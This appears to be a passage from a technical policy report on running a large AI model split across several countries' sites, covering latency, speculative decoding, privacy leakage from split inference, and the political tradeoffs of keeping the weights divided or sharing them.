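Borzunov and colleagues built Petals, an early system for running a large model on volunteers' servers that each held some of the layers. In 2023, it ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on 14 servers in Europe and North America at 0.83 tokens per second. In a controlled test with Llama 2 70B, cutting the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second barely changed the speed, but raising the round-trip time to 100 milliseconds lowered it from 2.29 to 1.57 tokens per second. The activations for one token take up only a few kilobytes, so delay affects speed far more than bandwidth does.

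Petals could also recover from a failure partway through an answer. When a server disappears, the keys and values it stored are lost, so the user's machine keeps everything it has sent to each stage and resends it to a replacement. In a test where one transfer in a thousand failed, Borzunov and colleagues found that this was 16 times as fast as restarting each 1,024-token text. An alliance whose answers took half an hour would need a similar method.

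Newer systems try to get several tokens from each trip through the stages. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. If the draft model makes three guesses and about 70 percent are right, each trip yields up to about three tokens.

The table shows how much such methods have helped, with speeds in tokens per second for one answer. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) reports a test on two laptops with an artificial delay. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, connected a local GPU to one in the cloud and took guesses from patterns in the model's calculations instead of using a draft model. The developer leyten, in *Shard*, ran a very large model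 on six GPUs spread across the United States, none of which held the whole model.

| Model | Delay | One token per trip | With guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two laptops | 100 ms each way | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Mistral 7B, local and cloud GPUs | About 80 ms round trip | About 8 | 8.7 to 9.3 |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters, six GPUs | 22 to 75 ms round trip per link | 1.9 | About 30 |

The laptop test added the same 200-millisecond delay per token as the four-site ring. That delay alone would have limited it to 5 tokens per second, but computation and other overheads reduced its plain speed to 2.8. At that speed, a 10,000-token answer would take about an hour.

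Most of the improvement in leyten's system came from overlapping trips through the pipeline. Guessing and a shorter return route raised the speed only to 2.9 tokens per second. It reached 16.6 when the coordinating machine kept guessing and sent out new batches before earlier ones had returned. A faster draft model then raised it to about 30. At that speed, a 10,000-token answer would take less than six minutes.

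Reinforcement learning may benefit less from having a draft model guess tokens. The laptops and leyten's system always chose the most likely next token, but INTELLECT-2 compared 16 answers to each question, and that rule would have made all 16 identical. Standard corrections let guessing work when tokens are sampled randomly, but *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* had not tested them. The draft model's guesses would also get worse as training changed the large model, unless someone retrained the draft. Anyone who held a draft that closely imitated the joint model would have a small version of that model.

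A split model may also expose what its users write. Cunningham kept the first and last layers on the user's machine and tested how much of the text the cloud host could reconstruct from the activations it received. The attack recovered about 59 percent of tokens when the user's machine ran two layers before sending activations, and 35 percent when it ran eight.

### The choices for a joint project

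An alliance could keep the model divided and accept slow answers. If guessing yielded three tokens per trip, the four-site ring would generate about 15 tokens per second and finish a 10,000-token answer in 11 minutes. The members would need memory for thousands of unfinished answers, and reinforcement learning would probably have to use fewer, larger updates. Users could hold a simple conversation at that speed, but they would wait a long time if the model reasoned at length before replying. The model would stop working for everyone if one member withdrew and the others did not restore its stage, although some governments might want that veto power.

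Bringing the sites closer together would shorten the wait. NVIDIA's 21-millisecond round trip between Chicago and Ashburn suggests that a hop of 1,000 kilometres takes about 10 milliseconds. Four such hops would take about 42 milliseconds, so a 10,000-token answer would take seven minutes without any guessing. In a test with a 120-billion-parameter model, leyten raised the speed from 28.8 to about 40 tokens per second by moving only the coordinating machine closer to the others. Prime Intellect also grouped machines partly by location in its public run to generate reasoning examples with a split DeepSeek model (*SYNTHETIC-2*, 2025).

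The drawbacks of this choice are as much political as financial. Neighbouring countries could each build a site near their common borders, but distant members would have to put their machines in another country. If several sites were in one country, its government could seize them all and assemble the model.

Sealed hardware would allow full speed over long distances. The sites could keep the training split by layers and send each new version of the weights, encrypted, to sealed machines that would assemble the whole model and write the answers. In the 101-billion-weight example, each site's quarter is about 50 gigabytes, which a link fast enough for the uncompressed pipeline could send in about six seconds. But if writing answers took as large a share of the computation as in INTELLECT-2, more than four-fifths of the alliance's computing would have to run on sealed machines. A host that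 broke into one of them would get the complete model.

The members could also give every member the full weights after pre-training. Reinforcement learning and use would then need only ordinary software and modest network links. Splitting the model during pre-training would still have had some value, since a government that left early would have taken only its own part of an unfinished model. But after the handover, any member could copy the model, retrain it for purposes the others opposed, or lose it to theft.
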